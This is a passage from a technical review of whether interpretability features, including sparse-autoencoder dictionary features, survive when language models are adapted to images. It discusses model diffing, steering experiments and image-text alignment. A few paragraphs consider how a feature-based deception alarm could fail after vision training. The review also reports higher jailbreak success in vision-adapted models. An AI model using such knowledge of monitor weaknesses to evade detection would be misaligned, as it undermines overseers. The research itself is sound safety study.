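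Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply to the 2026 critiques. Their original paper anticipated part of the argument. It accepts that two models can't converge fully if their inputs contain different information, but leaves open whether that limit matters in practice. Koepke and colleagues argue that it does. Phillip Isola, the senior author of the Platonic paper, had earlier told Quanta Magazine (2026) that half the community found the paper's idea obvious and the other half found it obviously wrong.

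### Similar geometry, different features

Even a perfect alignment score would not mean that two models have the same features. *Reality and Practice* points out that the mathematics of the Platonic hypothesis is purely relational, since it compares models only through the similarities between their representations. Rotating every activation in a model by the same rotation $R$ leaves those similarities unchanged:

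$$\langle R f(x_i), R f(x_j) \rangle = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j) \rangle$$

Suppose model A represents a dog as $(1, 0)$ and a sofa as $(0, 1)$, and model B uses the same representations rotated by 90 degrees, so that a dog is $(0, 1)$ and a sofa is $(-1, 0)$. The alignment score between the models is 1, but a dog feature that reads the first coordinate gives 1 for a dog in model A and 0 in model B. A dictionary trained on A would fail on B unless someone worked out the rotation first.

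There is some evidence that such a rotation can exist between real models. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, certain self-supervised models of different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation. It suggests that differences in training explain why language models only partly match vision models.

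Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, used steering to test whether models share concepts across modalities. They used the Jacobian lens to find a direction for each of 1,446 words, both in Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and in the image patches of Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model. They then found the rotation that best matched Llama's directions to Qwen3-VL's, leaving out "elephant" and "dog". Finally, they subtracted Llama's "dog" direction from its "elephant" direction, rotated the result, and added it to the patches of a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then answered that the animal was an elephant.

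Qwen3-VL had been trained on images paired with text, which could explain the match, but rotated word directions also steered image classifiers that had not been trained on text. Steering is stronger evidence than an alignment score because it shows that the shared structure can affect what a model does.

Fitting a rotation between two models doesn't extend directly to dictionary features, because a feature for deception, for example, may not correspond to any single word. It also requires both models' weights, so outside researchers can't do it for Gemini or Claude.

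There are other ways for the geometry to match while the features differ. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions captured most of the alignment between vision and language, in language models with 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. Features that lie mostly outside those dimensions could differ completely with little effect on the score. Identical activations can also yield different dictionaries, as Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries show.

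Alignment scores are even less direct evidence about circuits, because they compare the activations at a layer and contain no information about which attention heads and neurons produced them. Models can also behave identically while their activations have different geometry. Murphy and Brostow note that if the activations at one layer are stretched or skewed and the next layer undoes the change, the angles between activations change but the model's outputs stay the same.

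### A test with speech

A dictionary study can look for shared features directly, and one on a speech model gives some idea of where they might be. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) examines the text-to-speech model CosyVoice3. It uses a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, that reads a text prompt and then produces 25 speech tokens per second of audio. Text and speech pass through the same residual stream, much as text and image tokens do in Chameleon.

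The researchers trained dictionaries of 16,384 features at several layers. They classified each feature by the 20 tokens that activated it most. A feature counted as audio if at least 80% of these were speech tokens, text if at most 20% were, and mixed otherwise.

| Layer | Mixed features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42.6% |
| 12 | 47.3% |
| 14 | 40.9% |
| 20 | 4.1% |
| 23 (final) | 2.6% |

The peak at layer 12 is roughly where the semantic hub hypothesis predicts it. (The study gives the layer count as both 28 and 24, but it calls layer 23 the final one, so 24 is probably right.) By layer 20, 74.3% of the features were for audio, and Koriagin and colleagues suggest that the model is committed to predicting speech by then.

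However, the share of mixed features was already 42.6% at layer 0, before the model could have done much to connect text with sound. This makes it doubtful that a mixed feature usually represents a shared concept. A feature could respond to one thing in text and something unrelated in speech and still count as mixed.

Another model, Gemini, wrote a description of each feature from its strongest activations, then tested the description by trying to pick out further examples that matched it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, text features at layer 20 scored 0.921, audio features 0.653 and mixed features only 0.558. Some mixed features were clearly real, including one for the sound "ohl" in both writing and speech. But that feature concerns pronunciation, which matters more than meaning in a text-to-speech model.

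The dictionaries were also trained on text and speech together, so the study doesn't test whether features learned from text alone respond to sound. The steering experiments don't settle this either. Koriagin and colleagues raised the probability of laughter in the output from 0.015 to 0.791, but they intervened only on speech tokens.

The fall between layers 14 and 20 is probably the most useful result for anyone choosing where to look for shared features. A researcher who examined only layer 20 would conclude that text and speech have almost nothing in common in this model. The fall may be less steep in a model that takes in images but outputs only text, since its late layers don't have to prepare image tokens. Chameleon generates both text and images, so it is more like CosyVoice3 in this respect.

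## Language models given vision: which features survive

Researchers can directly test which features survive when a language model is given vision, because each vision-adapted model began as a text-only model, its parent, which they can still download and compare with it. Similarity scores between separately trained models provide only indirect evidence.

A group at the University of Oxford ran this test in two studies in 2026. The first, *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, examined LLaVA-MORE, which joins an image encoder to Llama 3.1 8B. The second, *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026), added PaliGemma 2, built on Gemma 2 2B, and InternVL3.5-2B, built on Qwen3-1.7B.

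### Stage-wise model diffing

Model diffing compares the features of two related models to find what the second kept, changed or added. The Oxford group used stage-wise model diffing, a version that Anthropic researchers published in 2024. It trains a separate dictionary for each stage of a model's training but keeps the same feature numbering.

The procedure starts from a public dictionary of the parent. All three parents have one for each layer, with 16,384 features per dictionary for Gemma 2 2B and 32,768 for the other two. The researchers ran 50,000 pairs from VQAv2, a collection of photographs with short questions about them, through the multimodal model and continued training the parent's dictionary on the resulting activations. Feature 500 in the new dictionary, for example, started as feature 500 in the old one and changed only through this training.

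The researchers trained three dictionaries on LLaVA-MORE, using a mask to choose which token positions counted towards the training loss. One learned to reconstruct only the text positions, another only the image positions, and the third the full sequence. Each photograph takes up 575 positions and comes before the question. The model processed the same inputs each time, so the text tokens had attended to the photograph even when the dictionary learned only from text positions. As a control, the researchers also trained a dictionary on the full sequence from random starting values.

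They then made two measurements. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained, which compares the reconstruction error with how much the activations vary around their average:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation at token $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ is its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation.

The second is the cosine similarity between a feature's old and new directions:

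$$c_f = \cos\left(W^{\text{parent}}_{\text{dec},f},\; W^{\text{multimodal}}_{\text{dec},f}\right)$$

Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space usually have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.88, an angle of about 28 degrees, is still a close match.

### Text positions and image positions

The reconstruction errors for LLaVA-MORE come from the first study:

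| Starting point | Positions in the loss | Training tokens (millions) | Mean FVU | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's dictionary | Text | 3.2 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.037 |
| Parent's dictionary | Image | 28.4 | 0.037 | 0.017 | 0.123 |
| Parent's dictionary | All | 31.6 | 0.032 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Random values | All | 31.6 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.198 |

The dictionary for text positions stayed closely aligned with the parent's at every layer. The one for image positions rotated strongly in the early layers and matched the parent's directions better in later layers. The full-sequence dictionary behaved like the image-position one, probably because about nine-tenths of its training tokens were image tokens. Both studies plot the cosine similarities by layer but don't print the values.

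The early rotation fits what Venhoff and colleagues found in Gemma 2, where unmodified text dictionaries mostly failed to describe image tokens before about layer 18. If a dictionary's early features must change this much to reconstruct image tokens, the parent's features described those tokens poorly.

An unexplained variance of 0.5% on text is very low compared with Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries for Claude, which left up to 35% unexplained. VQAv2 questions are short and similar, which probably makes them easier to reconstruct than varied prose. The result may not hold for a long letter or a computer program.

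The evidence for the contrast between text and image positions also comes from only one model, LLaVA-MORE, because Batra and colleagues don't plot it for the others. They use text-position dictionaries for the rest of their analysis. The group published its dictionaries on OX-PIXL's *MMDiff* page, which has text-position dictionaries for LLaVA-MORE and PaliGemma 2, and none for InternVL3.5.

### How many features changed

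Batra and colleagues compared each of about 426,000 features in PaliGemma 2 with the parent's feature of the same number, and with its best match anywhere in the parent's dictionary for that layer. They classed 96.41% as preserved, 3.36% as rotated in place and 0.23% as emergent, meaning the parent had no close match. No feature had moved to a different number.

A much larger group of features counts as "adapted" elsewhere in the same study. These features have cosines in the lowest quarter and were active when the model answered questions about images. In PaliGemma 2, the lowest quarter extends up to a cosine of 0.881, so most adapted features also count as preserved in the other classification. Adapted features make up about 20% of the dictionary for PaliGemma 2, 13% for InternVL3.5 and 5% for LLaVA-MORE.

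These percentages do not measure how much each model changed, because a quarter of the features will be in the lowest quarter even if vision training changed almost nothing. The differences between models mostly reflect how many of those features were active on the questions.

Some of the rotation also comes from training the dictionary rather than from changes in the model. Batra and colleagues retrained the PaliGemma 2 dictionaries for eight layers with a different random seed and data order. The average cosine between the two versions of a feature was 0.93 (0.928 to 0.937 across layers), and about 16% of features fell below 0.9. A cosine of 0.88 with the parent is therefore weak evidence that vision training changed a particular feature. The ten spatial features studied most closely were more stable, averaging 0.98 between seeds.

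### Features for spatial relations

The group looked for adapted features that represent spatial relations, because answering a question such as "Is the cup left of the plate?" requires both the words and the picture.

The researchers first kept adapted features that fired more often on spatial questions than on ordinary ones, with an odds ratio of at least 3. Such a feature might respond only to the word "left" in the question, so they replaced the questions with prompts such as "Describe how the items are arranged" and discarded features that stopped firing. About 60% of the candidates passed. The filter is fairly lenient, since the new prompts still concern arrangement and a feature had to fire on only one of the five.

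To test whether a feature affects the answers, Batra and colleagues removed its direction $v$ from the activations $y$:

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^\top v)\,v$$

They did this at every layer, but only at text positions. They then tested the model on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations in photographs, using the relations that the feature responded to most.

| Model | Spatial features found | Mean change in spatial accuracy | Largest drop |
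|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE | 711 | −10.1 points | 15.5 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | about 1,400 | −12.3 points | 30.6 points |
| InternVL3.5-2B | about 2,800 (estimated from a sample) | −14.6 points | 17.1 points |

Accuracy on general questions about images changed by at most 1.5 points. Removing random features from the same layers of PaliGemma 2 lowered spatial accuracy by about 0.5 points on average. The mean changes in the table cover at most ten features per model, which the researchers ranked by the size of the drop, so a typical spatial feature probably has a smaller effect.

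To trace what activates these features in LLaVA-MORE, the first study also replaced the image tokens with an average image token and used gradients to estimate which attention heads carried the missing information to a feature. A few heads in the middle layers had most of the effect, and some were involved in several spatial relations. One head in layer 13 attended to the relevant objects across different questions about what was "on top of" something.

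These features depend only partly on the image. Batra and colleagues replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, kept the question the same, and measured the features in PaliGemma 2 again. The average activation of spatial features fell by only 8.3%, compared with 21.8% for features related to unsafe requests and 36.8% for features related to reading text in images. The researchers call all three groups image-grounded, but the spatial features seem to be largely text features that also respond somewhat to the image.

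Batra and colleagues tested safety features in PaliGemma 2 using requests whose harmful intent is clear only from the accompanying image. Removing the top feature in each of six categories reduced how often the model engaged with the harmful request by 18 to 28 percentage points. The average reduction across 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points. Some removals made the model's output collapse instead of producing a refusal, so the researchers needed a filter to exclude those cases.

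To investigate whether these features come from the base language model, Batra and colleagues removed the same ten spatial directions from an earlier version of PaliGemma 2, before instruction tuning. Spatial accuracy fell by about 3 points on average, compared with 12 in the later version. They conclude that the model acquired most of its spatial features during multimodal fine-tuning rather than inheriting them.

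However, the earlier version could already process images, so the comparison doesn't include the text-only parent, Gemma 2. That model might already have had a feature for "left of", which later training connected more strongly to answers about pictures. The directions also came from the later version's dictionary, which gives that version an advantage.

### The parent's head start

A dictionary initialized from the parent model's dictionary is biased towards making features look preserved. Every feature starts with a cosine similarity of 1 to the parent's version, so a high cosine after training could mean that the model kept the feature, or only that moving it would have done little to reduce the training loss.

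This is a particular problem for rare concepts. When a feature is inactive on a token, that token gives training no information about how to change the feature's direction. In the runs where Batra and colleagues measured activity, nearly half of the features were never active. The directions of those features probably barely changed, even if the model changed a lot. A feature for deception could easily be one of them, since questions about everyday photographs rarely involve deception. Its cosine would then be close to 1 even if the multimodal model no longer represented deception that way.

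The random-initialisation control only partly addresses this objection. With the same data and training schedule, the randomly initialised dictionary left 5.0% of the variance unexplained, while the full-sequence dictionary initialised from the parent's left 3.2%. The parent's features are therefore a useful starting point for describing the multimodal model. But both dictionaries reconstructed image and text positions together, so the comparison doesn't isolate text. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 0.5% for the text-position dictionary, which had an easier task.

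The control's cosines with the parent's dictionary were also near zero, but this was inevitable because the control's dictionary was randomly initialised. Its feature 500 has no connection to the parent's feature 500, even if both dictionaries contain the same features in a different order.

Batra and colleagues tested whether a randomly initialised dictionary for LLaVA-MORE would yield useful spatial features. The ten features with the highest odds ratios were all in layer 5 and fired on every spatial test example, and removing them had almost no effect. However, they could not apply the rotation filter to this dictionary, and their ranking could not separate spatial features from features that were always active. The ranking may have caused this failure, and the test does not show whether the parent's features would have reappeared.

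A better reply to the objection is that the image-position dictionary also started from the parent's dictionary, with the same optimiser settings, yet its early features rotated strongly. The method can therefore detect a large mismatch. This comparison is also imperfect, because the image-position dictionary trained on about nine times as many tokens, so its features had more opportunity to move.

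The new dictionary starts as a copy of the parent's, so its error at the start of training measures how well the parent's dictionary fits the multimodal model. In the first study, the error on text positions started slightly higher in the earliest layers but fell almost immediately. The parent's dictionary seems to have fitted the multimodal model's text activations fairly well.

Rotation appears to help identify features specific to spatial questions. When Batra and colleagues selected features in PaliGemma 2 only by how much more often they fired on spatial questions, removing them cut general accuracy by 25.9 points. When they applied all their filters, including the one for rotation, removing the selected features cut general accuracy by only 0.1 points and spatial accuracy by 12.3.

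A stronger test would train new dictionaries from random values on the text activations of both models, then look for each feature's best match in the other dictionary. It would need to compare this match rate with the rate between two dictionaries of the parent, because even dictionaries of the same model differ. It would also need a version of the parent fine-tuned on text alone, to tell whether a change came from images or from fine-tuning in general. This control matters for LLaVA-MORE because OX-PIXL took the parent dictionary from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no instruction tuning.

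The deception alarm could fail even if the feature's decoder direction is unchanged. The alarm depends on the encoder, which determines when the feature is active, and the cosine compares only decoder directions. Neither study tests whether the same inputs activate a feature in the parent and in the multimodal model.

### Images in the middle layers

If vision training changes only part of a language model, findings about the rest should carry over more easily. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026) examines which layers matter most in seven vision-adapted models. After developers train the connector, they put most of these models through visual instruction tuning, which trains the language model on instructions about images.

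In one experiment, the researchers had image tokens skip a range of layers and stopped text tokens from attending to them there. Skipping the first six layers kept average performance above 90% of normal in every model they tested this way, while skipping about half of the network reduced it to chance. When they skipped only five layers at a time, the largest drops came around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B. When text tokens skipped even a few early layers, however, performance on language tasks collapsed.

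They also compared image questions with text versions in which a caption replaced the image. For each image question, they found its nearest neighbour among the other image questions and looked up that neighbour's rank $r_i$ in the text versions. The information imbalance for $N$ questions is

$$\Delta_{\text{img}\to\text{text}} = \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_i r_i$$

The score is close to 0 when the nearest neighbour is always the same in both versions (every rank is 1) and about 1 when the versions are unrelated (the average rank is about $N/2$). After visual instruction tuning, image and text representations at the last token of the prompt became much better aligned in the middle layers.

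In LLaVA-1.5-7B, instruction tuning changed the imbalance between image and caption tokens most in the middle layers, where it fell from 0.47 to 0.33. In the late layers, the imbalance was already 0.13 before tuning and 0.14 afterwards. The language model still had its original text-only weights before tuning, so image tokens could reach a text-like arrangement in the late layers even when the language model was unmodified.

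Palacios and colleagues then repeated visual instruction tuning while training only some of the language model's layers. They trained the connector in every version. The scores below are relative to a model with all layers trained:

| Model | Layers trained | Image tasks | Text-only tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–16 | 98.9% | 99.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | All others | 93.7% | 91.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | 8–25 | 100.4% | 100.0% |
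| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B | All others | 98.0% | 100.1% |

Training only the middle layers matched full training almost exactly and took 14% less time for LLaVA and 24% less for OneVision. Its advantage over training other layers was largest on tasks that depend heavily on the image, but training other layers also worked fairly well, especially in OneVision. Palacios and colleagues don't report results for training only the connector in this stage, so it is unclear how much of the performance required changing the language model.

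In the version of LLaVA with only layers 6 to 16 trained, the first six layers keep the parent's weights, so their features are exactly the same on text-only input. Features in the layers after 16 could still change, because those layers receive altered activations from the trained ones. The Oxford group also found most adapted features in the middle layers of LLaVA-MORE, where training was not restricted to those layers.

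In Llama 3.2 Vision 90B, separate added layers read the image, and multimodal training never updated the language model's weights. The language model's features are therefore guaranteed to persist when the input is only text, as they were in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment with Gemma 2.

### Behaviour can change when features survive

Palacios and colleagues used text scores to compare different ways of adding vision, but not to compare the multimodal model with the language model it was built from. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?* and found substantial changes on text-only tests.

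Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct scored lower than Qwen2-7B-Instruct on instruction following (48.6 versus 58.2) and mathematics (49.8 versus 60.0), but higher on a test of general knowledge (40.0 versus 35.1). In the 72-billion-parameter versions, mathematics fell less, from 70.0 to 64.7, but instruction following fell more, from 81.4 to 62.9.

Models often became less safe after they were adapted for vision. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 24.6% in Vicuna-7B to 44.4% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, its vision-adapted version, and from 1.5% in the larger Qwen2 model to 11.2% in its vision version. For the smaller Qwen2 model, the rate fell from 15.9% to 11.4%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adding a modality disrupts earlier safety training. However, the text and vision models were also trained on different instruction data, so the images may not be the cause.

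These tests did not measure features, but they limit what we can conclude from a feature's survival. A feature for harmful requests might still fire on the same text even though later layers no longer turn it into a refusal. A company could then still use the feature to detect harmful requests, but would have to repeat any steering experiment that relied on its effect. The same caution applies to circuits, such as the induction heads that help a model continue repeated patterns, because a feature can survive while the components that use it change.

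### Models with no text-only parent

All of these language models had learned their features before they processed any images. Fine-tuning starts from those features and creates little pressure to replace the ones that still work for text. LLaVA-1.5 learned to use images from about 1.2 million examples, so its training may have been too short to reorganise its features much. Qwen2-VL trained on more than 1.4 trillion multimodal tokens, and neither Oxford study tested whether features survive training on that scale.

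In a natively multimodal model, images influence the features from the start of training. The model could still learn the same feature for deception as a text-only model, because much of its evidence about deception would come from text. It could also divide concepts differently, for example by learning one feature for objects that look alike, where a text-only model has several because people write about those objects in different ways. Fine-tuning experiments can't distinguish these outcomes, because they begin with the text-only model's features.

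Stage-wise diffing doesn't work on natively multimodal models either, because they have no original language model whose feature numbering a new dictionary could keep. Palacios and colleagues leave the comparison with natively trained models to future work, which they hope will show how much of the middle-layer alignment depends on starting from a language model.

A direct experiment would be to train two models from scratch on the same text with different random seeds, and a third on that text plus images. If the multimodal model shared as many features with a text-only model as the two text-only models shared with each other, training on images would not have reduced the number of features that survive.

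## Reading image tokens with text-trained features

A text feature can remain after vision training but still respond only to words. To test for this, some researchers apply dictionaries trained on text to a model's image tokens and check whether the active features describe the picture. Others compare the directions of words and pictures without a dictionary. Their results seem to conflict, with image tokens matching text from the first layer, only late in the network, or never, depending on the model and the measure.

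### Late alignment in Gemma 2

In the experiment of Venhoff and colleagues with a frozen Gemma 2, text features began to describe image tokens at around layer 18 of 26. One of the three measures behind this result was the reconstruction error on image tokens. A low error means little by itself, because a dictionary can reconstruct almost anything if enough of its features are active at once. The researchers therefore also calculated the fraction of the dictionary that is active on an average image token:

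$$S_\ell = \frac{1}{F}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|f_\ell(V_\ell^i)\|_0\right)$$

where $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary at layer $\ell$, $N$ is the number of image tokens $V_\ell^i$, and $\|f_\ell(V_\ell^i)\|_0$ counts the features active on each. Suppose a word needs 80 features and an image token needs 800. Even if the errors are equal, the dictionary describes the word with a few relevant features and pieces the image token together from hundreds of loosely related ones.

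Neither number has an obvious threshold, so the researchers compared both with a text baseline. For each of 5,000 examples, they replaced the picture with a sentence containing the information needed to answer the question.

The remaining measure, GPT-4o's judgement of whether the features' descriptions match the picture, is lenient. One match among the three strongest features was enough, and the researchers did not check how often the descriptions would match the wrong picture. The test also starts from active features, so it can't measure how often a dog feature stays inactive on a picture of a dog.

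*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, grades this kind of evidence. A feature's description has moderate support if it predicts activity on new positive and negative examples, and stronger support if it also does so on negative examples that closely resemble the positive ones. By that standard, the Gemma 2 result is good evidence about where text features begin to fit pictures, but weak evidence about any particular feature.

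The model was also fairly weak at understanding images. It answered 39.6% of questions correctly on GQA, a test about photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose developers trained the language model as well. Some of the mismatch in early layers may therefore come from the linear map between the encoder and Gemma 2.

### Training image tokens to fit a text dictionary

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated these measurements with three image encoders and three frozen language models. Both Gemma 2 models again showed late alignment. At every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, however, the error stayed high, the image tokens activated too many features, and few descriptions matched the pictures.

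They conclude that delayed alignment is not universal. This result is worse than the original one for anyone hoping to use text features on images, because in Llama the dictionary did not begin to work at any later layer.

Freezing the language model may be part of the reason. LLaVA-MORE also uses Llama 3.1 8B, but its developers trained the language model on images. The dictionary that the Oxford group retrained for LLaVA-MORE's image tokens stayed closer to the parent's directions in later layers. The two studies measured different things, so this is only a plausible explanation.

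Kravets and colleagues then changed how the projector learns. Their method, VISTA, adds the text dictionary's reconstruction error to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell \in M} \|\text{SAE}_\ell(e_v^\ell) - e_v^\ell\|_2^2$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ penalises wrong answers, $e_v^\ell$ is the image tokens at layer $\ell$, $\text{SAE}_\ell(e_v^\ell)$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of them, and $M$ is the set of layers where the penalty applies. The encoder, language model and dictionary stay fixed, so the projector has to produce image tokens that the language model can use and that text features can reconstruct.

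With this penalty, image tokens matched text in error and sparsity from the first layer, even in Llama. That is partly what the researchers trained the projector to do. The match between descriptions and pictures was not in the loss, so it is a more independent test. It rose about threefold on average for Gemma 2 2B with DINOv2, an image encoder trained on pictures without captions. Results were similar on 500 images from a collection unlike the training photographs. The penalty slightly lowered the smaller Gemma model's scores on standard tests but improved most of Llama's.

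The researchers also tried to change what the model reported seeing in 100 photographs. They selected the patches covering an object, then subtracted the text feature for that object or added the feature for a different one. A language model scored each new description 2 if the edit worked without inventing other details, 1 if it worked but invented some, and 0 if it failed. The mean scores for Gemma 2 2B were:

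| Image encoder | Removal, ordinary projector | Removal, VISTA | Replacement, ordinary projector | Replacement, VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.22 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 1.46 |
| I-JEPA | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| CLIP | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

VISTA improved results substantially with DINOv2 but slightly worsened them with CLIP. Kravets and colleagues attribute this to how well each encoder preserves the location of information in the image. The image token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside the object's bounding box 93% of the time with DINOv2 and 20% with CLIP. In a CLIP-based model, a cat feature can be active on a patch of empty sofa. This would not matter much for a monitor that only checks whether a feature is active anywhere in the image, but it makes editing a particular object difficult.

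A few examples went beyond objects. When the researchers added a feature for danger to the patches covering a dog, the model changed its answer about whether the dog was safe to approach from yes to no. This is the study's closest example to a concept like deception, and the researchers give no success rate for such edits.

Successful steering also doesn't show that the model normally uses these directions. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive before the edit. VISTA shows that a developer can build a model whose image tokens a text dictionary can read. It provides little evidence about models trained without the penalty, and the left-hand column for each edit suggests that text features steer those models poorly.

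### Pictures made from words

The evidence for alignment from the first layer comes from the experiment in which Wybitul and colleagues turned words into pictures, mainly in the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. They took the activation $h_\ell(w)$ for a word and subtracted the average $b_\ell^{\text{lang}}$ for 100 other words, which leaves what is specific to that word. They then adjusted a grey image for 600 steps to maximise

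$$\cos\left(\sum_i \alpha_i\,(p_i - b_\ell^{\text{img}}),\; h_\ell(w) - b_\ell^{\text{lang}}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the activation at image token $i$ and $b_\ell^{\text{img}}$ is the average activation for plain grey. The weights $\alpha_i$ favour tokens that already resemble the word and, early in the process, those near the centre.

This kind of optimisation easily produces meaningless patterns that happen to work on one model. To discourage them, the researchers built each image from components at many resolutions, and shifted the image and added noise to it during training. They then asked GPT-5, which played no part in the optimisation, what each image showed.

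At layer 1, when given a hint about the category, GPT-5 recognised more than 50% of the animals, 70% of the seasons, 50% of the activities and 30% of the celebrations. Without hints, it reliably recognised only animals, and it failed on images for famous people and nationalities at every layer even with hints. The finding of "more than half" therefore applies to a few categories, not to all of the 100 or so concepts tested. The hint also raises the rate expected by chance. For example, a random guess at the season is right a quarter of the time.

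Many of the images contained the target word in writing. Wybitul and colleagues didn't count them, so it is unclear how often GPT-5 read the word rather than recognising what was depicted. The written words are interesting for a company scanning letters because they suggest that Gemma 3 connects writing in a picture with the corresponding word very early.

Recognisable images almost disappeared at layers 15 and 20 of 34, then partly returned for some categories in later layers. This is surprising because the semantic hub hypothesis predicts the most sharing in the middle layers. The missing images don't prove that alignment is absent, since the optimisation may have failed, but ordinary photographs gave a similar result. With 100 pictures of apples and 100 of oranges, each word was closer to its own fruit in early and late layers, but both words were closer to random noise than to either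 fruit between about layers 15 and 22. InternVL3 8B, another vision-language model, showed no such collapse, so the effect may be peculiar to Gemma 3.

### How both results can be true

The word-to-picture method subtracts an average from each modality, whereas a text dictionary receives image tokens as they are. A small example shows why this matters. Suppose activations have three coordinates. One is large for text, one is large for images, and one separates cats from dogs:

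| Input | Text | Image | Cat or dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "cat" | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| The word "dog" | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Picture of a cat | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Picture of a dog | 0 | 10 | −1 |

The cosine similarity between the vectors for the word "cat" and the picture of a cat is $1/101$, or about 0.01. Subtracting the average word vector from the first and the average picture vector from the second turns both into $(0, 0, 1)$, which raises the similarity to 1. Wybitul and colleagues would therefore find perfect alignment in this example.

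Suppose a text dictionary has a cat feature that adds 0.2 times the text coordinate to the cat-or-dog coordinate, then subtracts a threshold of 2. It gives 1 for the word "cat" and −1 for the word "dog", which ReLU turns into 0, so it works perfectly on text. For the picture of a cat, it gives $0 + 1 - 2 = -1$, so it stays inactive. Another feature that puts a little weight on the image coordinate, which is always 0 in text, would be active on every picture. The dictionary would fail to detect the cat, activate irrelevant features and reconstruct the image token badly, much as Venhoff and colleagues found in early layers.

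The modality gap, the separation between the regions that image and text tokens occupy, can therefore prevent a text dictionary from detecting a shared direction. The studies also used different models and different kinds of picture. Their results don't contradict each other. Someone studying how Gemma 3 organises concepts can expect some correspondence at layer 1, but that correspondence isn't reliable enough for applying an existing text feature with its existing threshold.

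Running both measures on the same model, with and without subtracting the averages, would show how much of the disagreement comes from the gap.

### Dictionaries trained on both modalities

A dictionary trained on image and text tokens together can show how many features the two modalities share. Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (*Line of Sight*, 2025) used 1.2 million captioned images to train such dictionaries at five layers of LLaVA-NeXT, a vision-adapted model built on the language model Vicuna 7B. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features, with an average of five active on each token.

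Human raters described the text examples that activated a feature and, separately, the image examples, then judged whether the two descriptions matched. Most representations were specific to one modality, but the share of features that raters judged multimodal rose in deeper layers. The rise appears only in a plot, and the sample was small, apparently 25 features per layer.

The raters' judgements agree broadly with the late alignment in Gemma 2. However, the researchers' steering experiments suggest that LLaVA-NeXT may not use image tokens in the layers where they most resemble text.

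To steer the model from one type of object to another, the researchers took the average image activation for the new type, subtracted the average for the original type, and added the difference to every image token. This changed the model's descriptions predictably and worked best in early to middle layers. For example, steering from hay bales to pizza made the model describe a picnic scene. Directions built from the objects' names, using either the model's output vectors or its activations on the words, worked no better than random directions.

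They also set all image tokens to zero at a single layer. Doing this in an early layer ruined the model's descriptions, but doing it after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. This test is imperfect because a model could fluently describe the wrong picture, but the effect of steering also faded with depth. If the image information needed for the answer has already reached later text tokens by layer 12, a text feature that first appears on image tokens in a late layer could correctly describe the picture without influencing the answer.

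Concepts have usable directions at LLaVA-NeXT's image positions, although Rajaram and colleagues could not find those directions from the corresponding words. A linear classifier identified the type of object from the averaged image tokens about as well as it did from the output of dedicated vision models. Combinations of only 20 dictionary features reproduced most of the effect of the image-based steering directions.

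*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) seems more favourable to shared features, but it does not show that image tokens contain them. Olson, Hinck and colleagues compared the features active in LLaVA 1.5 when it defined an object, such as a clock, with those active when it described a picture of one. The strongest features overlapped for nearly every type of object they examined. However, they took the features for pictures from the model's written response. If the response contained the word "clock", the comparison was between two pieces of text about clocks. The overlap therefore shows only that the model reaches similar features once it is describing the picture. The researchers describe the result as qualitative and preliminary.

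### Why image and text features split

The number of shared features also depends on the dictionary. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) formally defines a "modality-split" dictionary, in which an image and its caption share no active features even though the model places them near each other. A researcher who looked only at the features might wrongly conclude that the model represents images and text separately.

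Much of the work on this problem uses CLIP and similar models, which have separate encoders for images and text and learn to give a picture and its caption similar final vectors. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that dictionaries split because the same concept has somewhat different directions in the two modalities. They write an image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$ as

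$$x = \sum_i z_i\,\phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_i z_i\,\psi_i$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of concept $i$, $\phi_i$ its direction in images and $\psi_i$ its direction in text. Earlier methods assumed that $\phi_i = \psi_i$.

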